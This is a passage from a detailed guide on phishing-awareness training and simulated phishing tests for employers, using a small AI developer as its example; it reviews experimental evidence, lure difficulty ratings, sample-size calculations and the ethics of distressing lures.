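| Experiment | What the untrained group got | Untrained | Trained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues (second message, first-round clickers only) | A notice that they had clicked on a phish | 36.4% | 33.9% | −2.5 |
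| Lain and colleagues | No lesson | 5.2% | 6.1% | +0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | An error page | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.7 |
| Rozema and Davis | No course until after the test | 9.8% | 10.5% | +0.7 |

The experiments of Caputo and of Rozema and Davis had comparison groups too small to measure effects of this size with much precision. The other two are large enough to trust, but they found effects in opposite directions. Different lures, lessons and workforces may explain this, but nobody has shown which. An employer who buys the standard package should expect it to change the click rate by one or two percentage points at most, and should not be sure whether the rate will rise or fall.

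### Why other studies look better

Most published research on training reports far better results. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, from Leiden University, covered 142 papers and found that most reported positive effects, whatever the topic or method. But counting favourable papers gives badly designed studies the same weight as good ones, and it doesn't distinguish between knowing what to do and doing it.

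Leiden researchers drew that distinction in a 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 69 studies. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their conclusion that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes, while "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally". This is the best single summary of the research, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between studies, because those that end with a quiz measure knowledge, which training does improve.

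Caputo and colleagues' interviews show that people can know how to judge a link and still fall for phishing. Almost everyone they interviewed, including those who had clicked every time, could describe sensible checks, such as whether they knew the sender. Those who clicked did so because the subject interested them or because they were hurrying through their email.

Laboratory studies also test training under conditions that are rare at work. The participants are volunteers, often students, who know they are there to deal with suspicious messages. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the material. The test usually follows within days or weeks, but other studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that scores on security quizzes fall back to their pre-training level after four or five months, or even after one. Forgetting cannot fully explain why training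 does worse at work, however, because hospital staff who had taken the annual course within the past month did no better than the rest.

Other studies test the same staff before and after training. In 2005, New York State sent phishing messages to nearly 10,000 of its employees, and 15% began to enter personal details. Those who clicked got a reprimand and a message about phishing. Two months later, only 8% began to enter details. Caputo and colleagues recount this case, and their own experiment shows why it is weak evidence that training works. Their click rate also fell by almost half in three months, from 60% to 32%, but people who had no lesson did about as well as those who had one. The first lure had seemed to come from the organisation's own timecard system and was much more tempting than the second, which linked to a newspaper article.

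Easier lures alone can produce a large drop in the click rate. At the financial technology firm, the click rate was 15.0% for hard lures and 7.0% for easy ones, so switching from hard lures to easy ones would cut the rate by more than half even if staff learned nothing.

Testing only people who have just failed creates a similar illusion. Some of them clicked because they were tired or the lure happened to suit them, and would avoid the next one even without training. In Caputo's comparison group, which received no lesson, nearly two thirds of the people who clicked on the first message avoided the second.

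The strongest recent claim for continuous training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, the year-long company study whose testing schedule was described earlier. It reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, and infers the effect from a downward trend over the year. The baseline was measured in January, so six to eight months later was during or just after the summer, when a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week and many messages went unread. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing during hiring periods, so the rate would also drop whenever hiring slowed. The researchers adjusted for the month and acknowledge that this did not remove the problem entirely. Learning may well account for some of the 52% fall, but the study cannot show how much.

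Companies that sell training have the same difficulty and a stronger motive to overlook it. Lain and colleagues note that vendors credited training with improvements in Verizon's 2019 report on data breaches without giving results from a controlled experiment. The seller often supplies both the training and the simulated phishing messages, so it controls how hard the later tests are. A buyer who is shown falling click rates should ask how often untrained staff clicked on the same later messages, because without that figure the falling rates are not evidence that the training worked.

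### The case for training

There is still a good case for training. None of the experiments compared trained staff with people who had never heard of phishing. The hospital's untrained group took the annual course, as did everyone in Caputo's study, and the logistics company already had an awareness campaign. The experiments therefore measure what one more lesson adds in a workplace where most people know the basics, and cannot show what would happen if an employer stopped teaching the subject.

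Clicks are also only one outcome. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, and they counted a click as a failure even if the person would not have gone on to type a password. At the logistics company, staff kept using a new reporting button for 15 months with no drop in use, and about 10% of their reports arrived within five minutes of the message. Lain and colleagues estimate that if phishing reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, the security team would get between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. Telling staff about the button is a kind of training, and it may help more than lessons on spotting fakes, which have not clearly raised reporting in any of the experiments that measured it.

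Kweon and colleagues, whom Ho and colleagues cite, found that in a sample of 7,089 organisations in Korea, those that spent more time on training had fewer actual security incidents. Incidents are closer to what an employer cares about than click rates are. However, organisations that spend more on training probably also spend more on everything else that prevents incidents, so the training may explain little of the difference.

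Finally, the experiments tested cheap, mass-produced material. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that live teaching, with an instructor who answers each person's misunderstandings, might do much better, but none of the four trials tested it. Better content might not help, though. In a later, smaller study by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a lesson lowered clicks slightly, but no more than an email that only warned of consequences for failing again.

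Specialists still disagree about how to interpret these findings. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the question "hotly-debated" and asked three experts why so many programmes fail to change behaviour. Ho and colleagues would rather see the money go to hardware-key logins and to password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Their experiment tested neither, so that advice rests on other evidence.

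### Whether the results apply to AI developers

Hospitals and financial firms can apply these findings with little adjustment. AI developers need to apply them more cautiously, because none of the staff in the experiments worked at one. Lain and colleagues doubt whether their results extend to software companies or very small organisations.

Engineers probably start from a better position than most of the people in these studies, which leaves less for basic training to improve. At the logistics company, office staff who used computers all day clicked less often than branch staff who mostly used a single program, and reported 22% of the simulated messages, against 8% for the branch staff. But engineers are still vulnerable. The axios library was captured even though its lead maintainer was an experienced programmer.

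The larger difference is in the lures. Staff in the experiments received messages about parcels, parking fines and dress codes, and made one quick decision about each. Even in Caputo's "spear phishing" experiment, more than a thousand people received the same text. The attackers who approached AI specialists wrote to a handful of people and often built up a conversation first. None of the four experiments tested a phone call, a video meeting or two weeks of friendly contact, so they don't show whether preparing people for such approaches works.

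Prompt reporting worked well at the logistics company, but it helps less against a message that only one researcher receives. Checking a message through a second channel, which would have saved Frances Tull, should help more. Caputo and colleagues noticed that some people who never clicked were in effect doing this. Most of the people who never clicked remembered none of the messages and had probably deleted them unread, but most of those who remembered the timecard message had gone to the timecard website themselves to see whether anything needed doing.

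A developer with 60 employees is too small to settle these questions by experimenting on its own staff. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a five-point difference.

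## Choosing the content, timing and audience of training

The training employers usually run changes the click rate by at most one or two percentage points. A manager who runs it anyway has to decide whom to train, what to teach and how often to repeat it.

### Teaching everyone or only those who fail

At the hospital Ho and colleagues studied, embedded training reached only about one in ten employees in a typical month. Non-embedded training also reaches the rest. *Timing of Feedback After Phishing Simulations* (Yin, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment comparing immediate feedback for people who failed, delayed feedback for everyone, and both combined.

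*MIS Quarterly* has since published three experiments by the same team. In the experiments, described in University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025), thousands of students received simulated phishing messages. Some saw feedback as soon as they clicked, and others got a follow-up message days later. Students resisted phishing messages better over the next weeks and months when everyone had received the follow-up.

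The university's account gives no click rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The participants were also students, not employees. KnowBe4, which sells simulated phishing, provided money and software licences for more than 12,000 users. This support is less worrying because the result did not favour standard industry practice.

The follow-up differed from embedded training in timing and audience. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams*, co-author Gert-Jan de Vreede suggests that the delay helps because people told immediately that they have failed may feel embarrassed and defensive. But the wider audience is probably more important than the delay. At a Swiss company, staff who failed a test did about equally well afterwards whether they got a lesson immediately or the next day.

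A trial at a large health company in Florida gives a better estimate of the benefit. Researchers sent about 10,800 employees two simulated messages two weeks apart and randomly chose who would get feedback on the first. Among people who fell for the first message, an immediate explanation cut the share who fell for the second from 50% to 40%. Among those who had neither clicked on nor reported the first message, a follow-up email a week later cut that share from 22% to 20% and raised reporting from 7% to 10%.

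The follow-up email helped each recipient less than the immediate explanation did, but it reached far more people. Across the trial, about 89 of every 1,000 employees fell for the first message and about 800 ignored it. The immediate explanation therefore prevented about nine failures per 1,000 employees, and the follow-up email prevented about 16. An employer who teaches only the people who click would miss most of the combined benefit.

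In earlier laboratory studies, embedded lessons worked better than the same material sent as ordinary email, but laboratory volunteers are more likely than employees to read the lesson.

### Lessons, warnings and prizes

An embedded lesson teaches people, reminds them that phishing exists, and shows them that someone noticed their mistake. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* describes the Swiss company's experiment, which was designed to find out which of these matters. It randomly divided 4,554 employees into nine groups of about 500 and sent each person three simulated messages over six weeks in 2021.

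After a failure, staff got an immediate lesson, a lesson the next day, or no lesson. Some groups also got an email the morning after a failure, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Other groups could win a box of chocolates for reporting a simulated message. The control group got none of these, and its members never learned that they had failed.

The table covers the control group and the three groups that got only one of the measures. It counts people who failed at least one test by entering login details on the fake page.

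| What staff got after failing | People who failed | Clicked on all three messages | Entered details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Next-day lesson | 146 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Next-day warning, no lesson | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |

All three measures significantly reduced how often people entered their details, but only the next-day lesson and the warning significantly reduced repeat clicking. The warning worked as well as the immediate lesson at stopping people from entering their details and better at stopping clicks, although it didn't teach them how to spot a phishing message.

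The researchers conclude that lessons work mainly as reminders, and their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, usually because they were short of time or closed it once they knew it was a test. The few who had read it already knew the rules. Several said they valued occasional reminders. The older experiment by Caputo and colleagues also supports the conclusion, since people who learned only that they had clicked on a phish did about as well as those who also got a lesson.

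However, the Swiss company never tested a plain reminder. Its warning carried a threat and went to the manager, and supervisors made sure that staff completed the next-day lesson within a week. The two groups that clicked least were therefore the two with managers involved, so fear of looking careless could explain the result as well as a reminder could. The numbers are also small, since the 7.9% in the control group is ten people.

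An employer could send the same warning to employees and their managers, but the experiment did not measure whether this discourages reporting. Employees who expect their managers to hear about every mistake may hesitate to call security after signing in to a fake page, and the company needs that call within minutes. A short notice to the employee alone is safer, even though it may work less well.

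The chocolates made no detectable difference to reporting or failures. Most interviewees said a prize would not influence them, and some thought reporting was part of the job. Compulsory training after a second failure also made no detectable difference, but only about 20 people in the warning-only group failed twice, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

### What to show someone who has just clicked

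At the American university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked on one message were about twice as likely to click on the next, partly because some people are more prone to clicking. A better lesson would do little to change that tendency, but it might undo any harm done by the last failure, so an employer needs to separate the effect of the tendency from any effect of the failure.

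Comparing each employee with their own average is badly misleading. Suppose someone clicks on two messages out of ten at random. If we pick one of the messages they clicked on, one of the other nine is a click, or 11%. If we pick one they ignored, two of the other nine are clicks, or 22%. The person seems to have learned from failing, although nothing about them has changed. Applied to the university's logs, this method makes a click appear to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points, which a training company could present as evidence that its training works.

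Hydari and colleagues instead made two corrections. To account for lasting differences between people, they estimated how prone each person was to clicking, using facts such as their job, their department and whether they had clicked on their first test. They then checked whether people clicked more often after a failure than this estimate would predict. To account for recent history, they weighted the records so that people who had just clicked and people who had not were similar in their earlier clicks and reports.

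With neither correction, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. The increase was 9.8 points with only the correction for history, 1.4 with only the correction for lasting differences, and 7.1 with both. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the plausible limits.

The range is wide because the methods disagree, so more data of the same kind would not narrow it much. The paper's claim that lasting differences may explain 85% to 90% of the apparent effect of a click relies on the lower limit. At the upper limit, they explain less than 40%. Employers therefore have reason to be careful about assuming that repeat clickers are simply careless people whom no lesson can help.

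The effect also varied with the page people saw after clicking. Hydari and colleagues coded each page for four features. When a page had none of them, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6.2 percentage points. When the page addressed the emotion or mental shortcut that had led the person to click, the increase was about 1.3 points. When it also urged people to report such messages, the increase was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email, a very common lesson, made repeat clicking slightly more likely.

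These pages were not assigned at random, so the differences may come from the lures rather than the pages. The university used the emotional framing only after lures that played on curiosity, and people who fell for those lures were less likely to click again in any case. Still, an employer loses little by adding two sentences on how the message worked and how to report it.

The page should also make clear that the message was a test. Some of the Swiss interviewees thought the page was the IT department's protection against a real attack. Lain and colleagues had suspected the same mistake at the logistics company but had not confirmed it. Hydari and colleagues think a friendly page can also make clicking seem safe, because people at the university who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click next time than people who closed it within ten seconds.

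After someone clicked on a lure, their chance of clicking on the next one rose by about 4 percentage points if it used none of the same persuasion tactics, and by about 11 if it used exactly the same ones. People may be learning bad habits, or some may have a lasting weakness for one kind of message. In either case, a manager who varies the tactics can assess staff more fairly than one who keeps sending fake parcel notices.

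### How often to repeat it

The year-long experiment in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* is the main evidence for monthly tests. It covered more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, 2.8% in August and about 4.2% in the last three months of the year. Holidays and hiring may account for part of the decline.

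About 70% of people who failed once did not fail a second time. The paper describes this as people who failed and took the course being 70% less likely to fail again, but the figure does not compare them with any other group. For scale, 64.5% of all employees did not fail at all during the year.

During hiring periods, new employees failed at least three times as often as their colleagues, even though they had to complete an online course and score at least eight out of ten on a quiz before they could access internal systems. Passing a quiz is therefore poor evidence that a new employee is ready. The companies also held awareness sessions for all staff in June and October, but the researchers saw no significant short-term change after either.

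None of this shows that monthly tests work better than quarterly ones, because nobody at the 20 companies got quarterly tests. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), which used a much larger set of simulated messages, also reports that click rates kept falling over about a year, but that trend alone doesn't show which schedule is best.

Studies of how quickly staff forget their training give a rough upper limit on the time between lessons. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) followed a programme at a German public agency with 409 employees. Staff were still better at telling phishing from genuine email four months after the programme, but not after six. A later test at a university found a benefit after five months. Of the four kinds of reminder Reinheimer and colleagues tried, short videos and interactive examples worked best.

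These studies measured whether people could recognise phishing when asked to look for it. A busy employee's alertness may fade much sooner. In *School of Phish*, a real-world experiment with 515 people, the effect of an embedded lesson lasted at least 28 days, and a second lesson helped further. The Swiss researchers spaced their messages about two weeks apart for this reason, and suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because their messages were too far apart.

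Training may work best when the gaps between lessons grow longer over time. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* describes an eight-month trial of three schedules with more than 8,000 employees, who retained the most when the gaps lengthened. This fits the evidence that new staff need the most practice in their first weeks.

A sensible plan is therefore to give staff a refresher about every six months and brief reminders in between, with more frequent reminders for new staff. It makes sense to keep the refresher short, because Ho and colleagues found that hospital staff who had just taken the annual course clicked as often as everyone else. According to Hydari and colleagues, more frequent tests may backfire if people see a generic page after clicking.

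### Teaching the warning signs or teaching people to pause

Most courses teach rules, such as checking the sender's address, hovering over links and being suspicious of urgency. These rules are easy to teach and test, but they go out of date. At the 20 companies, messages that used urgency or authority succeeded no more often than others. Messages that asked for help or seemed to come from inside the company did somewhat better, though no single feature had much effect. An employee who has learned to look for threats and deadlines could miss a polite request that seems to come from a colleague.

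Like the people Caputo and colleagues interviewed, some of the Swiss employees knew the rules and still failed the tests. One who failed all three could recite the "golden rules" from the training page, and others blamed the number of emails they had to get through.

The alternative to teaching rules is to teach people to pause at certain moments and think about what they are being asked to do. Researchers call this mindfulness training, though it has little to do with meditation. Jensen, Dinger and colleagues compared it with rule-based training in *Training to mitigate phishing attacks using mindfulness techniques* (2017), an experiment with 355 students and staff at an American university. Ten days after the training, people who had learned to pause resisted a simulated phishing attack better than those who had learned rules or had no training.

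This is promising, but ten days is too short to show whether the habit lasts. A single prompt may also not be enough to create a habit. Yeng (2026) primed hospital staff before a simulated attack. The primed group clicked less, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

People also need to know when to pause. "Pause when something feels wrong" is poor advice, because people judge their own certainty badly. Hydari and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wang, Li and Rao (2016), in which 600 people judged whether emails were genuine and rated their confidence. About 80% were more confident than their accuracy justified, and their confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right.

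The request itself is a more reliable trigger. Staff can learn to stop whenever a message or caller asks them to sign in, install something, send money or change someone's access, even if the request seems normal. Frances had no strong reason to doubt the email about her conduct case, but she could have noticed that it ended with a request to sign in.

The rule still depends on employers giving people time to follow it, so a manager who praises instant replies undermines the training. In another study that Hydari and colleagues summarise, Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023) tested 133 employees in a university's finance division and found that teams under more time pressure were easier to deceive.

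### A syllabus for an AI developer

This syllabus is for all staff and contractors at a company like Frances's. "Tested" means a randomised experiment measured how people responded to later simulated messages. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect, covers only part of the item or comes from a weaker comparison. The time intervals are judgements, since no experiment has established the best ones.

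| What to teach or do | Who and when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show people how to report a message and whom to call if they have already clicked | New staff and contractors, before they get access (15 minutes) | Partly tested: staff do use a reporting button, but no experiment compared ways of teaching it |
| Send simulated messages, changing the persuasion tactic each time | Everyone, two weeks, six weeks and three months after joining, then every three months | Partly tested: growing gaps did best in Luo's trial |
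| Send a note explaining the last simulated message and how to report one | Everyone, a few days after each test (2 minutes) | Tested, on students and health-company staff |
| Show a short page that says it was a test, how the lure worked and how to report it | Anyone who clicks, immediately | Partly tested: nobody assigned the page designs at random |
| Run a refresher with practice emails | Everyone, every six months (20 minutes) | Partly tested: people recognise phishing better, but may not click less |
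| Practise pausing at any request to sign in, install, pay or change access, then making a second-channel check | Everyone, as part of each refresher | Partly tested: pausing did well in one experiment, which did not cover the check |
| Walk through real attacks on AI staff, including the fake support request, the committee invitation and the update during a call | Everyone, once a year (20 minutes) | Untested |
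| Hold an announced drill, in which a message identifies itself as a test and asks people to report it | Everyone, once a year (5 minutes) | Untested: the Swiss researchers proposed it |

After the first year, the program takes each person a little over an hour annually. It leaves out prizes, which had no detectable effect, and warnings copied to managers, which could discourage people from admitting a mistake. The 20 priority staff also need to rehearse responding to the slower, more personal approaches that attackers use against people with valuable access.

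## Running a phishing test and reading its results

An employer can use simulated phishing as practice, as a reminder or as a measurement. Practice and reminders need little planning, but measurement needs a lot, because the click rate depends on the lure, the mail filter and the time of year as well as on the staff.

### Settling the question and the permissions

The security lead should first write down one question and what the company will do in response to each possible answer. The question should be specific enough to design a test around, such as "Do people who have taken the new refresher report more messages than people who haven't?" rather than "How vulnerable are we?" A company measuring the effect of one campaign also has to hold back its other phishing training until the test is over, as Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm point out in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*.

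The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises employers to check with their HR department before running any simulation. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* explains that nobody can spot every phish, so punishing people for clicking on the employer's own emails "starts to resemble entrapment". In Germany, according to Volkamer and colleagues, an employer must consult the works council, which represents staff, before covertly assessing them. Data protection law in Europe may also prohibit identifying individuals, and trademark law may limit the use of another company's logo in a lure.

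The financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied tells new employees that phishing tests are a condition of employment. This notifies employees but doesn't obtain their consent, since they can refuse only by turning down the job. A company can be fairer, while keeping the test dates secret, if it tells staff and contractors what it records, who sees their names, and which consequences it will never impose on someone who fails.

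### Rating the lures

Slides from NIST show click rates between 3.2% and 49.3% across a set of exercises. A click rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the phishing email was for people to detect, so NIST developed the Phish Scale to rate that difficulty. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

The rater first counts cues, the features of an email that might reveal that it is phishing. An email with fewer cues is harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, hidden link addresses, generic greetings and threats. The rater counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes make five cues. One to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

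Next, the rater judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. This part has five elements, each scored 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Four of them make the email more convincing: it resembles a workplace process, it is relevant to the recipients' jobs, it fits current events, and it makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. The fifth is how much relevant training or warning the recipients have had. The rater adds up the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A total of 10 or less means weak alignment, 11 to 17 means medium, and 18 or more means strong.

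Suppose Frances Tull's company, the 60-person AI developer, is considering two lures. One is a clumsy notice about an undelivered parcel, sent to everyone in December. It has five language mistakes and ten other cues. The other is a tidy message saying that a computing job has stopped and the reader must sign in to restart it. It has six cues and would arrive while the company is busy training a large model.

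| | Parcel notice, all staff | Stopped job, Frances's team | Stopped job, finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 15 (many) | 6 (few) | 6 (few) |
| Resembles a workplace process | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Relevant to their jobs | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Fits current events | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about not clicking | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Earlier training or warnings (subtracted) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Premise alignment | 4 (weak) | 24 (strong) | 2 (weak) |
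| Difficulty | Least difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |

The same email is very difficult for Frances and only moderately difficult for the finance staff, who don't run computing jobs. The company therefore has to rate a lure separately for each group that receives it, with help from someone who knows that group's work. At the financial technology firm, two security staff rated each lure independently and brought in a third person when they could not agree.

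Staff at that firm clicked on lures rated hard on the scale about twice as often as on those rated easy. But difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, so although the scale is useful for comparing tests, it can barely predict what one person will do.

The scale also has some awkward features. An email's resemblance to a work process counts as a cue, which lowers its difficulty rating, but also increases premise alignment, which raises the rating. Subtracting points for training makes sense only if training works, so a tester comparing trained and untrained staff should give both groups the same score on that element. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful now that attackers can use AI to write messages without the usual mistakes. An email with few cues always rates at least "moderately difficult", so most well-written lures end up at the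 top of the scale.

### Who gets the training, and how many people that takes

The easiest way to get an untrained comparison group is to delay training for some people until after the test. The lead should choose them at random within each department, because managers who volunteer their teams are probably more careful to begin with. The lead should also assign lures at random so that both groups get the same mix.

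The difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose 10% of untrained staff click, and training lowers this to 8.3%, a fall of 1.7 percentage points, as at the hospital. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, the number of people needed in each group is:

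n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With these click rates, n = 7.84 × 0.1661 ÷ 0.000289, or about 4,500 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference in click rates, detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. A fall in the click rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 people per group. Ho and colleagues' figure of 2,100 for a five-percentage-point difference is higher, but it fits the same formula if half of staff click at the start and the tester wants 90% power.

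With 100 people per group, the margin of error on the difference in click rates is about 8 percentage points. If training really lowered the click rate by 1.7 points, the test could easily show anything from a fall of nearly 10 points to a rise of about 6.

Frances's company could put 30 people in each group. We would expect about three of the untrained 30 to click. Even if nobody in the trained group clicked, that would be weak evidence that the training worked, because three clicks would all fall in the same group by chance about one time in four. Four tests a year would give 120 messages per group, so reaching 4,500 would take about 38 years. Most AI developers therefore can't measure their training's effect by click rate.

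### Sending, counting and telling people afterwards

A simulated message has to get past the mail filter, so testers usually add a rule that lets it through. Volkamer and colleagues warn that a broad rule may let real phishing through too. The rule should be as narrow as possible and have an end date, and a second person should confirm that it has been removed. If a simulated message gets through only because of the rule, the test measures how people handle messages they would not normally see.

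The help desk needs to know about the test in advance. Volkamer and colleagues saw several organisations abandon or shrink their campaigns because staff reports overwhelmed the people handling them. Someone should also have the authority to stop the test at once, since a real attack may arrive on the same day.

The tester then records how many people clicked, how many submitted a password, how many reported the message, and how long the first report took. The fake login page should record that someone typed a password, but never the password itself. People who asked whether the message was genuine are also worth counting, because the company wants staff to ask.

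Some employers never tell people that they fell for a test, or blame a fault in the email system. This deceives staff again and teaches them nothing, though it may avoid embarrassment. It is better to debrief all staff within a few days, explaining the lure and giving company-wide results, with the number of people who reported the email before the number who clicked. A staff meeting works well because people can object. A debrief sent by email should contain no link or attachment, because attackers can pose as the organisers of a phishing test and offer people their "results".

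### Numbers that look better or worse than they should

A click-rate target gives managers a reason to send tests that few staff will fail. Rozema and Davis note that a company could meet a target of about 2% by using easy-to-spot lures that look nothing like a sophisticated attack. The hospital could have met that target by sending only its Outlook password lure. Two of the hospital's researchers made the same point in a conference talk, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. The person whose performance depends on the result should not choose the lures, and the company should report its results separately for each level of difficulty.

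Mail filters, antivirus programs and browser extensions may also open a link to check it, and the testing system records this as a click by the employee. If software opened the links sent to six people at Frances's company, the click rate would be 10% before anyone had read the message. The tester can send the same message to a few mailboxes that nobody uses, where every click must come from software. Clicks within a second or two of delivery also suggest that software opened the link.

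The system counts a report only when an employee presses the reporting button, so it misses people who rightly phone the help desk or walk over to the security team instead. Volkamer and colleagues also describe staff who deliberately click every link in protest at what they see as a trick by their employer.

Colleagues also warn one another, which makes a low click rate hard to interpret. One person may have spotted the phish and told 20 others who would have fallen for it. In a comparison of trained and untrained staff, these warnings pass between the groups and hide part of any difference. The tester could assign whole teams to each group, but people in a team behave alike, so the test would need even more people. Telling staff not to warn each other would be worse, because they might also stay quiet during a real attack.

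### What a small developer can measure

A small company can still measure how quickly it would find out about an attack. At the financial technology firm, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes and 90% within 18.8 hours. Rozema and Davis also found that the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 lures that drew both, with a median lead of about half an hour. That is enough time to remove the message from other inboxes, but only if a person or an automated system acts on the report immediately.

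Fast reporting depends on having enough recipients. If each person reports independently at the 5.62% rate that Hydari and colleagues found at the university, a message to all 60 employees has a 97% chance of being reported at least once. The chance is 16% for a message to three people.

Reporting also depends heavily on a few people. People at the university who had reported one message reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A small company may therefore be relying on three or four alert colleagues, and it should check whether phishing still gets reported when they are away.

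The security lead can record:

- how long the first report took, and how long the security team then took to remove the message and cancel any stolen session
- how many people can use the reporting button when asked to
- how many people who clicked on a test or a real phish told someone themselves
- how many real phishing messages staff reported before the security team knew about them

The company can check whether each of the 60 people can use the button today, so there is no sampling error. If eight of them can't find it, the lead knows which eight to help. Response times will vary from one test to the next, so a single fast result proves little, but a six-hour delay is worth fixing even if it happens once.

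### Lures that hurt people

On 14 December 2020, employees of GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting, received an email offering a $650 holiday bonus. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) reports that the email asked them to fill in their details by that Friday. Two days after the email, the security chief told about 500 of them that they had failed a phishing test and had to retake a course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year.

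The test was also poorly designed, because the email came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain and an employee who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong. A spokesman defended the email as similar to real attacks but apologised for it, NDTV reported. Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, had apologised three months earlier for a test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

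On Sunday 18 August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent its employees a phishing test disguised as an alert about an Ebola case on campus. The university's health centre had to correct the false information the same day, in *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024). Alicia Riley, who teaches there and studies deaths from infectious disease, believed the alert at first. She reported it and received a message congratulating her on identifying a simulation. She replied, "What kind of sick joke is this?", according to the local news site Lookout. The university's security chief apologised for causing panic, for possibly undermining trust in public health messages and for spreading harmful information about South Africa, where the email said the patient had travelled.

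Hughey (2024) told staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the university had based the simulation on a real incident. Attackers' use of cruel pretexts is a weak reason for an employer to use them too. A tester can make a lure difficult without offering people money they need or telling them that a deadly disease has reached their workplace. The hospital's most effective lure was about a change to the vacation policy.

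Rozema and Davis left out distressing subjects such as family emergencies. *Phake phishing*, by the security vendor Sophos, also rules out personal details taken from social media and pretexts about financial hardship or job security. Before approving a lure, the security lead should ask someone outside the team what a colleague would do if they believed it for a whole day.

### Stress and trust

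Ordinary lures can upset people too, though the evidence is mixed. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) studied an unannounced test at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. About 27% clicked and 18% reported the message. The researchers immediately sent both groups a questionnaire, which 408 people answered.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people who had clicked rated their current stress at 5.40, compared with 3.39 for people who had reported. But the clickers rated their stress on an average working day at 5.50, so they were about as stressed as usual, while the reporters were well below their usual 4.81. Much of the gap may come from reporters feeling pleased that they had caught the phish. When asked directly, though, the clickers said they felt slightly more stressed than before. They were also less confident than the reporters about recognising phishing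 in future.

Most respondents approved of the test, and about 84% of those who answered the open questions thought such campaigns were effective. But one person who had clicked wrote of feeling "worthless within the company". Only 5.4% of the people who clicked or reported took part, and nobody measured their stress or confidence beforehand, so the study can't show how common such reactions are or how much the test contributed to them.

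The damage to trust matters most when a real attack arrives. Volkamer and colleagues describe how someone who falls for a real phish may not report it because they assume it was another test and the company has already recorded the failure. If Frances thought that about the email from the compliance office, the attacker would keep her session for longer. The company should tell staff to report every suspicious message, including ones they are sure are tests, and should never reply with irritation when they do.

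### People who keep clicking

Some employers punish staff who fail phishing tests. *Phishing Your Staff*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes organisations that are beginning to adopt a culture of blame. In a CREST experiment, punishment made people less likely to fall for phishing, as did every other measure the researchers tried. But people found punishment unfair, and it raised their anxiety and mental workload. Forced training had the same drawbacks and also made people worse at their main task. The researchers recommend a brief lesson, which had none of these drawbacks.

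Luck is another reason not to punish people. Suppose all 60 people at Frances's company are equally careful and each has a 10% chance of clicking on any test. With four tests a year, about three people will click at least twice in a year, and with monthly tests about 20 will. A manager looking at the records from the monthly tests would see about 20 repeat offenders, although none is more careless than the rest.

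People differ in how prone they are to clicking, so some repeat clickers need help. In a private conversation, the company may learn that someone handles 200 messages a day from strangers, or that their phone hides the sender's address. If the person can copy the model weights, the company can't just rely on them to improve. It can give them a phishing-resistant login or remove access they don't need, which protects the company whether the person was careless or unlucky.

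A promise not to punish staff for failing phishing tests also has to cover falling for real attacks, as Volkamer and colleagues argue, because staff can't tell the two apart. The company can still discipline someone who deliberately breaks a rule, such as by sharing a password with a friend.

### Surprise tests or announced drills

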